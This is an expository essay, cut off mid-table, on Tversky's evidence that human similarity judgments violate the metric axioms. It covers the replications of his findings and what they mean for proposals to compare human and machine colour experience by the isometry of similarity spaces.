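# Tversky's violations of the metric axioms in similarity judgments, and what they mean for matching human and machine experience

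## Similarity as distance, and the proposal to compare experiences by their structure

In a similarity judgment, a person says how alike two things are. They may give a number, choose between items, or simply answer "same" or "different". Psychologists use these judgments to explain how people sort objects into kinds, why they mistake one thing for another, and how they apply what they know about one case to the next. In the 1970s, nearly all models of similarity were geometric. They represented each item as a point in a space and the dissimilarity of two items as the distance between their points. In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1977) argued that human judgments do not follow the rules that distances must follow.

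Tversky's argument now bears on the study of consciousness. Some philosophers and neuroscientists propose to describe experiences by how similar they are to other experiences. It is hard to describe what seeing red is like on its own, but most people will agree that red looks more like orange than like green, and experimenters can collect thousands of such judgments. If the judgments can be represented as distances in a space, researchers can ask whether two people, or a person and a machine, have the same space.

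### From judgments to distances

The most direct way to collect similarity data is to ask for ratings. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) analyses data in which people rated how similar the animals in two photographs were, from 0 to 10. *Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024) lists some alternatives, in which participants pick the odd one out of three, choose which reference image is most like a target, or arrange pictures so that similar ones lie close together. Researchers can also measure similarity without asking people to judge it, by counting how often they mistake one item for another or call two different items "same", or by timing how long a task takes. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* (Kob, 2023) describes experiments in which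 participants looked for a picture from one category among masking pictures from another. They took longer to find cars among houses than faces among houses, which suggests that cars look more like houses than faces do.

Whatever the task, the result for N items is a table with N rows and N columns and an entry for every pair. When larger numbers mean "less alike", it is a dissimilarity matrix. Here is a small one, with invented numbers:

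| | red | orange | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| orange | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| blue | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Real matrices are much larger. A hundred items require roughly 10,000 judgments, so researchers usually pool answers from many people. In one of Marjieh and colleagues' tasks, each participant gave at most 200 answers, while the matrix for 120 images has 14,400 cells. A pooled matrix describes a population and may not describe any one person's experience.

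A distance, in the mathematical sense, obeys three rules, the metric axioms. Write d(a,b) for the distance from a to b. Then:

- Minimality: d(a,a) = 0, and d(a,b) is never less than 0.
- Symmetry: d(a,b) = d(b,a).
- The triangle inequality: d(a,c) ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c).

The table satisfies all three axioms. Its diagonal is zero, its two halves mirror each other, and its largest entry, 6, is less than 2 + 5. Small changes would violate them. If people had rated red and blue as 8 apart, the triangle inequality would fail, because the route through orange is only 7. If they had rated orange as 2 away from red but red as 3 away from orange, symmetry would fail. If they sometimes called two identical blue patches "different", so that the entry for blue against itself rose to 1, minimality would fail. Tversky thought that real data violate all three axioms, or come close. He called minimality "somewhat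 problematic", symmetry "apparently false" and the triangle inequality "hardly compelling".

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) represents each item in a similarity matrix as a point. It compares the distances between the points with the entries in the matrix and moves the points until the misfit, or "stress", stops shrinking. Metric MDS fits the distances to the numbers themselves, while non-metric MDS requires only that pairs judged more alike end up closer together. The experimenter must also choose the number of dimensions. Marjieh and colleagues chose four, the smallest number at which stress fell below the customary limit of 0.2 for all their data.

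The three colours in the table can be drawn as a triangle with sides 2, 5 and 6. If red and blue were 8 apart instead of 6, no such triangle would exist, but MDS would still produce a picture. If it minimises the squared error, it places the three colours on a straight line, with red and orange 2⅓ apart, orange and blue 5⅓ apart, and red and blue 7⅔ apart, so that every distance is wrong by a third of a unit. The distances in such a picture always satisfy the metric axioms, because all distances in ordinary space do. A neat colour circle is therefore no evidence that the judgments behind it were metric. Testing that requires looking at the misfit or, better, at the raw judgments.

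Psychologists have favoured these spaces partly because of a regularity that Roger Shepard, a pioneer of MDS, proposed in 1987 as a universal law. When someone learns that one stimulus has an important property, Shepard proposed, their tendency to generalise the property to another stimulus falls off exponentially with the distance between the two in psychological space. In the simplest form, s = e^(−d), similarity is 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 3. Shepard and Kannappan (1990) give the reasoning in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. The learner assumes that the first stimulus lies in some "consequential" region of the space, but does not know the region's location, size or shape. Many of the possible regions that contain the first stimulus also contain its close neighbours, but few extend far from it. Averaging over the possible regions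 gives a curve that is close to exponential.

Shepard found the pattern in small sets of simple stimuli: geometric shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colours, which he tested with pigeons as well as people. Marjieh and colleagues tested it on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each, using 214,200 similarity ratings and 390,819 answers to questions such as how likely one animal is to have an enzyme if another has it. For the similarity ratings, an exponential curve fitted better than a straight line in every category, accounting for 85 per cent of the variance against 78 for animals, and 58 against 44 for fruits. The answers to the enzyme questions were noisier, and the exponential curve accounted for only 20 per cent of the variance for vegetables. A quadratic curve did nearly as well as the exponential throughout, so the data are better evidence that the curve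 drops steeply and then flattens than that it is exactly exponential. Nosofsky (1988) had already reported identification and categorisation data that followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve instead.

This success is weaker evidence for the metric axioms than one might expect. Before fitting any curve to the enzyme data, Marjieh and colleagues made the matrices symmetric. If people put the chance of generalising from the first image to the second at 0.8, and from the second to the first at 0.5, the formula they took from Shepard replaces both figures with √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. They also set the similarity of every image to itself at 1, because a few images had scored lower with themselves than with some other image, which they attributed to noise. These choices are sensible for testing Shepard's law, but they remove the deviations that would count against symmetry and minimality, so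 the law can hold in the cleaned data whether or not those axioms hold in the judgments.

### Quality spaces and two kinds of structuralism

A quality space is an ordering of experiences by how alike they are. Colour is the standard example. Hue runs around a circle, saturation increases outwards from grey, and lightness runs from bottom to top. Light itself has no such circle. Visible wavelengths lie along a line from about 400 to 700 nanometres, but purple looks similar to both blue and red and so joins the two ends. The colour solid is also lopsided, since yellows can be lighter than blues. (That is a matter of shape. Asymmetry in Tversky's sense is a difference between the judged similarity of a to b and of b to a, and a lopsided space can be perfectly metric.)

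Other senses have quality spaces too, some better founded than others. The space for pitch is a helix. For smell, Henning published a prism in 1916 with six primary odours, which he and two collaborators had settled on during a walk through a botanical garden (Paßler and Doerig, 2024, *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*). The number of primary odours and dimensions is still disputed. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, finds such spaces in virtually every discipline that studies consciousness, under names that include "qualia spaces", "phenomenal spaces" and "Q-spaces". Their proponents hope that mathematics can describe an experience more fully than words do. These spaces need not have a metric. Fleming and Shea's definition of a subjective similarity space, for example, allows one but does not require it.

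Structuralism about experience has a strong and a modest version. The strong version holds that an experience's relations to other experiences make it the type it is, red rather than green. In *Phenomenal Structuralism*, the philosopher Chalmers finds a view of this sort in Rudolf Carnap's *Aufbau*, which characterises experiences wholly by their phenomenal similarity to one another. Nelson Goodman worried that a single similarity relation cannot capture everything about what experience is like. Chalmers replies on the structuralist's behalf that richer sets of relations may be available.

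Kob defends the modest version, which is a claim about method. Scientists can use similarity relations to pick out experiences and look for their basis in the brain, while leaving open whether there is more to an experience than its relations. In Kob's main example, people view eight colours of equal brightness and saturation. A computer can work out which colour they are seeing from activity in either of two regions of the visual cortex, V1 or V4, but only the activity patterns in V4 form something like a colour circle. That makes V4 the better candidate for a basis of colour experience. Fleming and Shea point out that this inference works even if the similarities are a contingent property of colour experiences and not part of what makes them the experiences they are.

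The difference affects how much a violated axiom matters. If relations constitute an experience, getting their form wrong means getting the experience itself wrong. If relations are only a way of locating experiences, a metric space might be only slightly inaccurate, which is often good enough for that purpose.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a common tool for comparing structures. Researchers build one dissimilarity matrix from judgments and another from patterns of activity in a brain or an artificial network, then calculate the correlation between the two. They have to specify which items correspond, such as red with red and blue with blue, but not which dimensions of the two spaces correspond.

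A newer method, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, drops that requirement too. It takes two unlabelled distance matrices, D and D′, and searches for the matching of items with, roughly, the smallest total of (D(i,j) − D′(i′,j′))², where i′ and j′ are the partners of i and j. If the total is zero, the matching is an isometry, meaning that every distance in one space equals the corresponding distance in the other. The researchers check the labels only afterwards, to see whether red was matched with red. *Is my "red" your "red"?* reports that the colour structures of people with typical colour vision can be aligned from similarity relations alone, and that those of colour-blind people could not be aligned with them. According to *New Scientist*, the work is the strongest evidence so far that people share colour experiences, a reading that IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are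 mistaken* disputes.

The same research group has applied the method to language models. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) took ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same colours from written codes. They used LAB, a standard system of colour coordinates, as a baseline.

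| Compared with typical human ratings | Correlation of matrices | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB coordinates | 0.71 | 4.3% |

Random matching would be correct about 1 per cent of the time. LAB comes close to GPT-4 on correlation but fails almost completely on matching, so a high correlation is a far weaker result than a near-isometry. Kawakita and colleagues compared only ratings and did not look inside the models.

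### The argument for an isometry criterion

Others do propose to look inside. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes a plan to compare the relational structure of a model's internal representations with the structure of human experience as estimated from behaviour. Put together with the claims above, this suggests a general argument for comparing human and machine experience:

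1. Human experiences in a given domain, such as colour, have a similarity structure.
2. People's similarity judgments reveal that structure.
3. The structure is a metric space.
4. A machine's internal states in the same domain also form a metric space.
5. An isometry between the two spaces, exact or near, is evidence that human and machine share an experiential structure. (On a stronger reading, the isometry is what sharing one amounts to.)

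Tversky's findings are compatible with step 1, since a similarity structure does not have to be metric, but they directly challenge step 3. If judgments reveal the structure of experience, and the judgments are asymmetric, then the structure seems to be asymmetric too. Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues favour the structural approach, but in *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (2026) they accept that judgments of colours, faces and objects often violate symmetry or the triangle inequality, and they offer a non-metric formalism partly for that reason.

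A defender of step 3 can reply that the violations arise somewhere between the experience and the answer. This keeps the metric but makes step 2 the problem. Paßler and Doerig treat something like step 2 as an assumption that the whole enterprise needs, namely that under standard conditions, similarity ratings are systematically related to the structure of experience. The ratings could be systematically related to that structure without matching it exactly, but then someone has to say how they distort it and how to correct for the distortion.

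Even if judgments obeyed the axioms, step 3 would need more support. Tversky noted that the axioms are weak, since they all hold if every pair of identical items is assigned 0 and every other pair 1. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, make a similar point about consciousness. If one metric on a set of experiences satisfies the axioms, so does the same metric multiplied by any positive number, and the axioms don't determine which of these is the metric of experience. Kleiner and Ludwig ask for something in the experience itself that changes exactly when the structure does.

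Step 4 looks safe, but only because of the researchers' choice of measure. A network's response to a stimulus is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and *Engineering Sentience* (2025) measures the similarity of two responses by the Euclidean distance between the lists. Euclidean distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality by definition, so no discovery about the network could show otherwise. Whether the machine's own behaviour fits this metric is still an open question.

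These problems also affect step 5, which needs an isometry between two metric spaces. If the human side is not a metric space, no exact isometry exists, and a near-isometry may match the machine only to what remains of the human data after averaging and symmetrising.

None of this shows whether the machine has any experience. A printed copy of the human dissimilarity matrix would match human colour structure perfectly, though the paper it is printed on has no experience of colour. Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026) hope to compare experiences across individuals by their geometry, but in *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* they restrict their theory to systems that there is independent reason to think conscious, and they deny that having the right geometry would make a system conscious. With language models, there is also a more ordinary explanation for a match. People have written a great deal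 about which colours look alike, and *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* warns that structure found in such models may be inherited from human data.

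## Asymmetry and unequal self-similarity in human judgments

Tversky pointed to two kinds of evidence against minimality, which seems the safest of the three metric axioms. Minimality requires every stimulus to be at distance 0 from itself and no closer to any other stimulus. First, when people judge whether two identical stimuli are the same or different, they answer "same" more often for some stimuli than for others. Suppose they do so 95 per cent of the time for one identical pair and 85 per cent for another. If distance falls as the rate of "same" answers rises, the two pairs have different distances, which cannot both be 0. Second, in recognition experiments, people sometimes identify an item as another item more often than as itself.

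The recognition results count against minimality only if errors measure similarity. Someone who tends to guess "O" when unsure will misname many Qs, even if no Q looks more like an O than a Q to them. Ratings are less open to this bias. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, expected unequal self-similarity to be rarer in direct ratings than in confusion data, and deliberately built a model in which it cannot occur. Violations of minimality are therefore mainly a concern for researchers who build their matrices from confusion data.

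### Countries and figures

Tversky mainly challenged the symmetry axiom, and he began with how people phrase comparisons. In "a is like b", a is the subject and b is the referent. People say that a son resembles his father and that an ellipse is like a circle, but rarely the reverse. Tversky thought that people generally make the more prominent item the referent. Swapping the two can also change the meaning. He read "a man is like a tree" as implying that the man has roots, and "a tree is like a man" as implying that the tree has a life history.

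Tversky and Itamar Gati tested this on Israeli students with 21 pairs of countries, such as the USA and Mexico. One group of 69 students picked the more prominent country in each pair, and in all but one pair more than two-thirds of them made the same choice as the experimenters. Another 69 chose which of two wordings they preferred for each comparison. For all 21 pairs, most students preferred the wording that made the less prominent country the subject. For example, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only 3 preferred the reverse.

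People might prefer one sentence over another without judging the similarity to be different, so the experimenters also asked two groups of 77 people to rate the similarity of the same pairs of countries on a 20-point scale. One group rated how similar Poland is to the USSR, for example, and the other rated how similar the USSR is to Poland. The prominent country came first in about half of each group's pairs, so that one group giving higher ratings overall would not skew the result. On average, ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first (t(20) = 2.92, p < .01).

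*Studies of Similarity* (Tversky and Gati, 1978) reports a small average difference between the two directions, 0.42 of a point on the 20-point scale. The difference was larger for some pairs, such as China and North Korea, whose rating rose from 13.1 with China as the subject to a little over 14 with North Korea as the subject. For other pairs, the difference was opposite to the prediction. People rated the USA as more similar to West Germany than West Germany to the USA, although they considered the USA more prominent.

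Two further studies found the same asymmetry. In the first, 46 people rated how different the countries were, and they rated the prominent country as more different from the other than the reverse, by 0.63 of a point. The second study used 16 pairs of geometric figures. In half of the pairs, one figure had better form than the other, and in the rest, one was more complex. Two groups of 67 people rated how similar the left figure was to the right one, with the positions reversed for the second group. Ratings were 0.56 of a point higher when the more salient figure was the referent, on the right (t(15) = 2.94, p < .01). So the effect did not depend on knowledge of world politics. Eleanor Rosch had already reported a similar effect for colours, lines and numbers.

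Tversky and Gati did not think these effects invalidated geometric models. They called the effects "relatively small" and said symmetry could be a good first approximation. Tversky rejected symmetry only as a universal principle. In the country study, the average of the two orders would differ from each by about 0.2 of a point, a difference few users of multidimensional scaling would notice.

### The contrast model

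Tversky's explanation was that people compare features. Each item has a set of features, A for item a and B for item b. The similarity of a to b rises with the features they share and falls with the features that only one of them has:

S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

Here A∩B is the set of features that a and b share, A−B is the set of features only a has, and B−A is the set of features only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, which depends on factors such as intensity, familiarity and good form. The weights θ, α and β are nonnegative and vary with the task.

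The formula allows asymmetry but does not require it. To see when it arises, subtract the similarity of b to a from the similarity of a to b. The shared features cancel, leaving:

S(a,b) − S(b,a) = (α − β) × [f(B−A) − f(A−B)]

The similarity of a to b equals the similarity of b to a only if α equals β or the two items' distinctive features are equally salient. Tversky's focusing hypothesis is that people attend more to the subject of a comparison than to its referent, so the subject's distinctive features get more weight (α is greater than β). In that case, a is more similar to b than b is to a whenever b has the more salient distinctive features. Tversky and Gati give the example of a toy train, which is quite similar to a real train because the real train has most of its features. A real train is less similar to a toy train because it has many features that the toy lacks, and people attend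 to those features more when the real train is the subject.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let North Korea and China share features with a total salience of 5, let China's own features have a salience of 6 and North Korea's a salience of 2, and set θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. Then:

- North Korea to China: 5 − (0.5 × 2) − (0.2 × 6) = 2.8
- China to North Korea: 5 − (0.5 × 6) − (0.2 × 2) = 1.6

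The same formula makes self-similarity unequal across items. Tversky defined his scale only for pairs of distinct items, but if a is compared with itself, there are no distinctive features and the formula reduces to θf(A). With the numbers above, China's similarity to itself is 11 and North Korea's is 7. A more salient item is therefore more similar to itself than a less salient item is to itself, which violates minimality.

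If saliences simply add up, the formula can also take another form:

S(a,b) = (θ + α + β)f(A∩B) − αf(A) − βf(B)

The first term is the same in both directions, and each of the others depends on only one item. For North Korea to China, the sum is 8.5 − 3.5 − 2.2, which is again 2.8. In this version of the model, the asymmetry comes from each item's prominence and its position in the comparison, while the part that depends on both items is symmetric. Johannesson, drawing on a review by Nosofsky, notes that several models of asymmetric data likewise combine a symmetric similarity with a bias for each item.

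Johannesson's model multiplies a symmetric similarity by the ratio of the two items' prominences. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs from a set of nine colours, in both orders. The model's average error was 0.03, compared with 0.22 for a purely symmetric model. Some of that improvement comes simply from the extra parameters, which can fit noise. The estimated prominences also did not peak at pure red, where Johannesson intuitively expected them to.

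### Attempts to find the effect again

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the rating asymmetries. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) tried to extend Tversky's finding and were surprised not to find it. In their first experiment, 84 students rated pairs of animals and pairs of countries, including five of Tversky's own pairs. The order within a pair made no difference, even when the question specified a feature, such as how similar North Korea is to China with respect to size. Their second experiment used 30 varied pairs, such as a zebra and a skunk, and also failed to produce the asymmetry.

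By far the largest test was in *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), which repeated 28 published findings with participants from 36 countries and territories. In its repeat of the country study, 3,549 people rated similarity, and the asymmetry was practically zero. FORRT's entry on *Studies of Similarity* in an online atlas of replications lists the attempt as failed. None of the separate samples showed a significant effect in the predicted direction, although some should have if the overall result were due only to people around the world disagreeing about which of two countries is more prominent.

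The effect does appear when each person rates both orders. In Aguilar and Medin's third experiment, people rated a pair in one order and then immediately in the other. Bowdle and Medin (2001), in *Reference-point Reasoning and Comparison Asymmetries*, also collected both ratings from each person, for 32 pairs including animals, colours and countries. In the table, a positive gap means ratings were higher with the prominent item as the referent, as Tversky predicted.

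| Similarity ratings | Scale | Orders rated by each person | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Gati, countries | 1–20 | one | 0.42 |
| Tversky and Gati, figures | 1–20 | one | 0.56 |
| Aguilar and Medin, countries only | 1–9 | one | 0.09 |
| Aguilar and Medin, animals only | 1–9 | one | 0.00 |
| Aguilar and Medin, varied pairs | 1–9 | one | −0.06 |
| Klein and colleagues, countries | 1–20 | one | −0.01 |
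| Aguilar and Medin, selected pairs | 1–9 | both | 0.25 |
| Bowdle and Medin, varied pairs | 1–20 | both | 1.18 |

Aguilar and Medin hoped that having people rate both orders would draw attention to the direction of the comparison, and perhaps it did. Asking the same question twice with the names swapped may also have suggested to people that the experimenter expected two different answers. The design cannot separate these explanations. Aguilar and Medin had chosen the 12 pairs for this experiment because people agreed about which item was more prominent, but only 9 pairs went the predicted way. That is about the same proportion as the 15 of 21 they count in Tversky's original study.

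Bowdle and Medin also cite asymmetric ratings for melodies and for comparisons between oneself and other people. But Aguilar and Medin reran one such study, by Catrambone and colleagues, with the original materials and procedure. They found an asymmetry of less than a tenth of a point, which was not statistically reliable.

The failures are puzzling because the conditions for Tversky's explanation seem to be present. Aguilar and Medin asked some participants to list the features that came to mind as they rated each pair. In the similarity task, they listed more distinctive features for the subject than for the referent in 23 of 29 pairs, as the focusing hypothesis would suggest, yet their ratings showed no asymmetry. Prominence may be part of the problem. In Tversky's data, people preferred the country they called more prominent as the referent. In Aguilar and Medin's data, judgments of prominence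 hardly matched preferences for the referent. For example, 86 per cent of people thought a kangaroo more prominent than a rabbit, but only 35 per cent preferred to say that a rabbit is similar to a kangaroo. If prominence is several things at once, a theory that uses it to predict the direction of asymmetry makes no clear prediction.

### Does the sentence create the asymmetry?

*Similar, and similar concepts* (Gleitman et al., 1996) argued on linguistic grounds that "similar" is a symmetrical word and that the asymmetry comes from the sentence around it. The paper reproduced Tversky's effect with 20 words that people intuitively regard as symmetrical, including "equal" and "identical". This poses a problem for Tversky's interpretation, because equality is symmetrical even though telling an ordinary citizen that they are equal to the president has a different point from telling the president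 that they are equal to an ordinary citizen.

In the proposed mechanism, the grammatical subject is the "figure", the thing under discussion, and the noun after the verb is the "ground", a fixed landmark. A bicycle can be next to a garage, but when the researchers asked when one would say that a garage is next to a bicycle, people invented scenes such as a small garage on wheels circling a huge statue of a bicycle. Gleitman and Partee (2020), in *Symmetry and Symmetrical Predicates*, describe an experiment with nonsense nouns. People read that "the zup is similar to the rif" and then said which of the two was more important, famous, old or big. They tended to choose the rif, and since neither word means anything, they must have relied on its position in the sentence.

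This experiment shows that position can make an item seem prominent. It does not explain why nearly all of Tversky's students wanted China in the second position, which requires that the two countries already differ in some way. But two items can differ without the relation between them being asymmetric. For example, a mountain is more prominent than a bicycle, yet the distance between them is the same in both directions.

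Bowdle and Medin found evidence for something like the linguistic account. People preferred to put the more prominent item second both for "similar" (4.77 on a six-point scale where 3.5 meant no preference) and, less strongly, for "different" (4.03). This counts against a common explanation, that people prefer "North Korea is similar to China" because that order makes the similarity seem greatest. If that were the reason, they should reverse the order for "different", since China should seem more different from North Korea than the reverse. Bowdle and Medin conclude that people use prominent items as reference points for understanding others. They also suggest that a comparison can change how someone thinks of the less prominent item, pulling it closer to the reference point, in which case the ratings don't measure a fixed pair of representations.

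Tversky and his linguistic critics agree that order should not matter when people are asked how similar a and b are to each other, because the question singles out neither item. Researchers who want a symmetric matrix could ask the question this way. When Bowdle and Medin tried it, the average rating was 11.42, close to the 11.02 that others gave with the prominent item as the referent and well above the 9.84 for the reverse. People seem to have supplied a direction themselves. The contrast model can accommodate this result only by lowering the weights on distinctive features in the neutral question, and the model doesn't explain why they should fall by that amount. A neutral question therefore gives anyone building a quality space one number per pair, but that number may be the rating for one particular direction.

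### Asymmetry without sentences

The best answer to the linguistic objection comes from experiments that don't use sentences about similarity. Tversky and Yoav Cohen showed 32 people pairs of block letters on a noisy screen. Each letter appeared for about one millisecond, with 630 milliseconds between the two, and participants pressed one of two keys to say whether the letters were identical. In each block of trials, participants knew in advance which letter was the standard, and Tversky treated that letter as the referent. In 19 of the pairs, one letter contained all the strokes of the other, as E contains F, and he took the fuller letter to be more prominent. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1 per cent of the time when the fuller letter was the standard, and 12.4 per cent when the simpler letter was (t(31) = 4.41, p < .001).

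Grammar cannot explain this result, but there is a more mundane explanation than the focusing hypothesis. A viewer may easily miss a stroke on a noisy screen. Someone who expects an E and glimpses an F can therefore suppose that they missed the bottom bar and answer "same", while someone who expects an F and glimpses an E cannot explain the extra bar that way. The asymmetry would then reflect what people can infer from a poor glimpse, and might vanish if they could see the letters clearly.

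The Morse code data are older and more extensive. Ernst Rothkopf (1957) played pairs of signals to 598 people, who said whether the two were the same. Tversky reanalysed the 555 pairs of signals of different lengths. People answered "same" more often when the shorter signal came first for 336 pairs, and when the longer came first for 181, with 38 ties. The average difference between the two orders was 3.3 percentage points, rising to 4.7 for pairs in which the longer signal contained the shorter one. In a later study by Wish, which used three-tone signals, the difference was 5.9 points.

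With so many pairs, chance is not a plausible explanation, but the results are a weak test of Tversky's theory. Unlike the letter experiment, Rothkopf's had no standard, so the design didn't determine which signal was the subject and which the referent. Tversky inferred this from the result. He assumed that longer signals are more prominent and that people focus on the subject, and concluded that the first signal must be the subject. If the result had gone the other way, he could have concluded that the second signal was. The data establish that order matters, but they don't explain why. One possible explanation is memory, since a listener has to hold the first signal in mind while hearing the second. *Well-Formed Stimuli Lead to Perceptual Asymmetries in Discrimination* reports order effects for musical chords and rhythms, and connects them with how readily people form a stable mental representation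 of a well-formed stimulus.

Tversky also cites a study by Garner (1974) in which people saw a dot pattern and picked a similar but not identical one from a set. They usually chose "good" patterns as matches for "bad" ones, and not the reverse. Because people could see all the options, neither brief exposure nor difficulty thinking of an answer explains their choices.

*Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli* (Polk, Behensky and colleagues, 2002) used a task closer than any of these to the colour ratings that researchers use to compare people with machines. Participants rated the similarity of colours after seeing some colours more often than others, and this difference in exposure alone produced predictable asymmetries. The result is hard to explain by counting distinctive features, because a single colour has no long list of features to weigh, although Tversky did name frequency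 among the sources of salience. The result also means that two people with the same colour experiences could give differently asymmetric ratings simply because one had recently seen more of a certain shade.

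## The triangle inequality and why it is hard to test

Tversky's case against the triangle inequality begins with an example he adapted from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because the two countries are close together. Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics (both were communist in 1977, when Tversky was writing). But Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If dissimilarity were distance, the dissimilarity between Jamaica and Russia could not exceed the sum of the other two, which are both small, so Jamaica and Russia should be at least moderately similar.

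Tversky offered this as an illustration and gave no ratings for the three countries. He wrote that such examples "do not necessarily refute" the triangle inequality, although he thought they made it a poor foundation for a theory of similarity. The example does show that similarity is not transitive, since a can be like b, and b like c, without a being like c. But the triangle inequality allows Jamaica and Russia to be far apart, as long as the distance between them is no more than the sum of the other two distances. Showing a violation requires numbers that can meaningfully be added.

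### Why ratings alone cannot refute it

Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of Jamaica and Cuba as 2, of Cuba and Russia as 3, and of Jamaica and Russia as 9. These ratings violate the triangle inequality, because the distance from Jamaica to Russia through Cuba is 5, less than the direct distance of 9. Adding 4 to each rating gives 6, 7 and 13. This removes the violation, because the distance through Cuba includes the added 4 twice and now equals the direct distance of 13. The order of the pairs and the differences between their ratings stay the same.

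This is consistent with the original ratings. A rating scale puts pairs in order, and the steps between its numbers may be equal, but it does not establish which number stands for zero distance. The Celsius scale has the same limitation. It makes sense to say that one day was 10 degrees warmer than another, but not that it was twice as warm, because the zero is a convention. Testing the triangle inequality means adding two dissimilarities and comparing the sum with a third, which only makes sense if the zero is in the right place.

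Adding a large enough constant to every dissimilarity rating removes all violations of the triangle inequality, however many items were rated, because once the largest dissimilarity is no more than twice the smallest, no two can add up to less than a third. Violations of symmetry can't be removed this way. If people rate the dissimilarity of China to North Korea as 6, and of North Korea to China as 5, no rescaling that preserves order can make the two numbers equal.

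The size of the constant may still tell us something. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, points out that one can construct examples in which the constant has to be very large compared with the ratings themselves, which makes the triangle inequality less plausible psychologically. If the three ratings were 1, 1 and 20, for instance, the constant would have to be at least 18, and the results would be 19, 19 and 38. Jamaica would go from being a twentieth as far from Cuba as from Russia to being half as far. That is hard to believe, but there is no agreed point at which a constant becomes too large. (Changing the ratios between distances also matters for isometry, which compares the distances themselves.)

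Taking square roots, like adding a constant, can remove a violation of the triangle inequality. The numbers 2, 3 and 9 violate it, but their square roots, about 1.4, 1.7 and 3, satisfy it. Rescaling can also create a violation. The numbers 6, 7 and 13 satisfy the inequality, but their squares, 36, 49 and 169, do not. So if only the order of the ratings is meaningful, checking whether they satisfy the triangle inequality gives no evidence for or against it.

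### A test that uses only order

In *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, Tversky and Gati (1982) made the axiom testable by combining it with segmental additivity, the assumption that distances add up along a single dimension. If b lies between a and c on that dimension, the distance from a to c is the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. The usual geometric models of similarity all assume this.

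Drawings of house plants that differ only in leaf length and pot height can show how the test works. Three of the plants, a, b and c, form a line. They have short, medium and long leaves, respectively, and all are in low pots. Another three, p, q and r, form a corner. Plant p has short leaves and a low pot, q has medium leaves and a low pot, and r has medium leaves and a tall pot. Only the leaves change from p to q, and only the pot changes from q to r.

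1. Along the line, distances add up: d(a,c) = d(a,b) + d(b,c).
2. Around the corner, the triangle inequality applies: d(p,r) ≤ d(p,q) + d(q,r).
3. Suppose people judge that neither step around the corner is larger than the matching step along the line: d(p,q) ≤ d(a,b) and d(q,r) ≤ d(b,c).
4. Then the ends of the corner cannot be further apart than the ends of the line: d(p,r) ≤ d(a,c).

Steps 3 and 4 depend only on which of two pairs people judge more dissimilar, so adding a constant to all the ratings, or rescaling them in any other way that preserves their order, cannot change the results. If people judge the segments around the corner to be no larger, but judge its ends to be further apart, then either the triangle inequality or segmental additivity is false.

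Tversky and Gati expected that result because the contrast model predicts it. Suppose each shared attribute adds 3 to the similarity of two plants and each step of difference subtracts 1. Neighbouring plants on either route share one attribute and differ by one step on the other, so their similarity is 2. The ends of the line have the same kind of pot and differ by two steps in their leaves, so their similarity is 1. The ends of the corner share nothing and differ by one step on each attribute, so their similarity is −2. All four steps are equal, but the ends of the corner are much less alike than the ends of the line. Tversky and Gati's coincidence hypothesis is that objects that differ on two dimensions are more dissimilar than a geometric model would predict from their differences on each dimension.

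They tested the hypothesis in studies with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms. In some studies, participants judged similarity or dissimilarity directly. Others used classification, inference or recognition errors. All the studies supported the hypothesis. Because the effect appeared across these different tasks, it is unlikely to come from the way people use a rating scale. The finding is also sturdier than the rating asymmetries in the previous section because it does not depend on which item people mention first.

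But Tversky and Gati drew this conclusion only for separable dimensions, roughly those that a person can attend to one at a time, like the leaves and the pot. The size of the effect depended on how separable the dimensions were, how obvious it was that the stimuli varied along two dimensions, and how easily people could tell the levels of each dimension apart.

Some dimensions are not separable. For example, it is hard to notice the lightness of a colour patch while ignoring its saturation. Hyman and Well, in *Perceptual separability and spatial models*, compared ordinary patches with cards on which one part varied only on the first colour dimension and another part only on the second. For single patches, similarity judgments fitted the Euclidean rule, which treats the two differences as the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle and the longest side as the overall distance. For stimuli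 with perceptually distinct dimensions, the better rule may be the city-block rule, which adds the differences. Whether people can separate two dimensions affects how they combine them, though both rules obey the triangle inequality.

Much of the work on quality spaces uses single patches of colour, which Tversky and Gati's conclusion does not cover. Their conclusion is more of a problem for attempts to construct a metric space for faces, objects or scenes, which people can readily separate into features.

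### What a defender can give up

Since the test combines two assumptions, a defender of the triangle inequality can keep it by abandoning segmental additivity. For example, a rule that adds the square roots of the differences on each dimension satisfies all three metric axioms. In the table, each single step has a size of 1.

| Rule for combining differences | Ends of the line | Ends of the corner |
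|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 2 | 1.41 |
| City-block | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of square roots | 1.41 | 2 |

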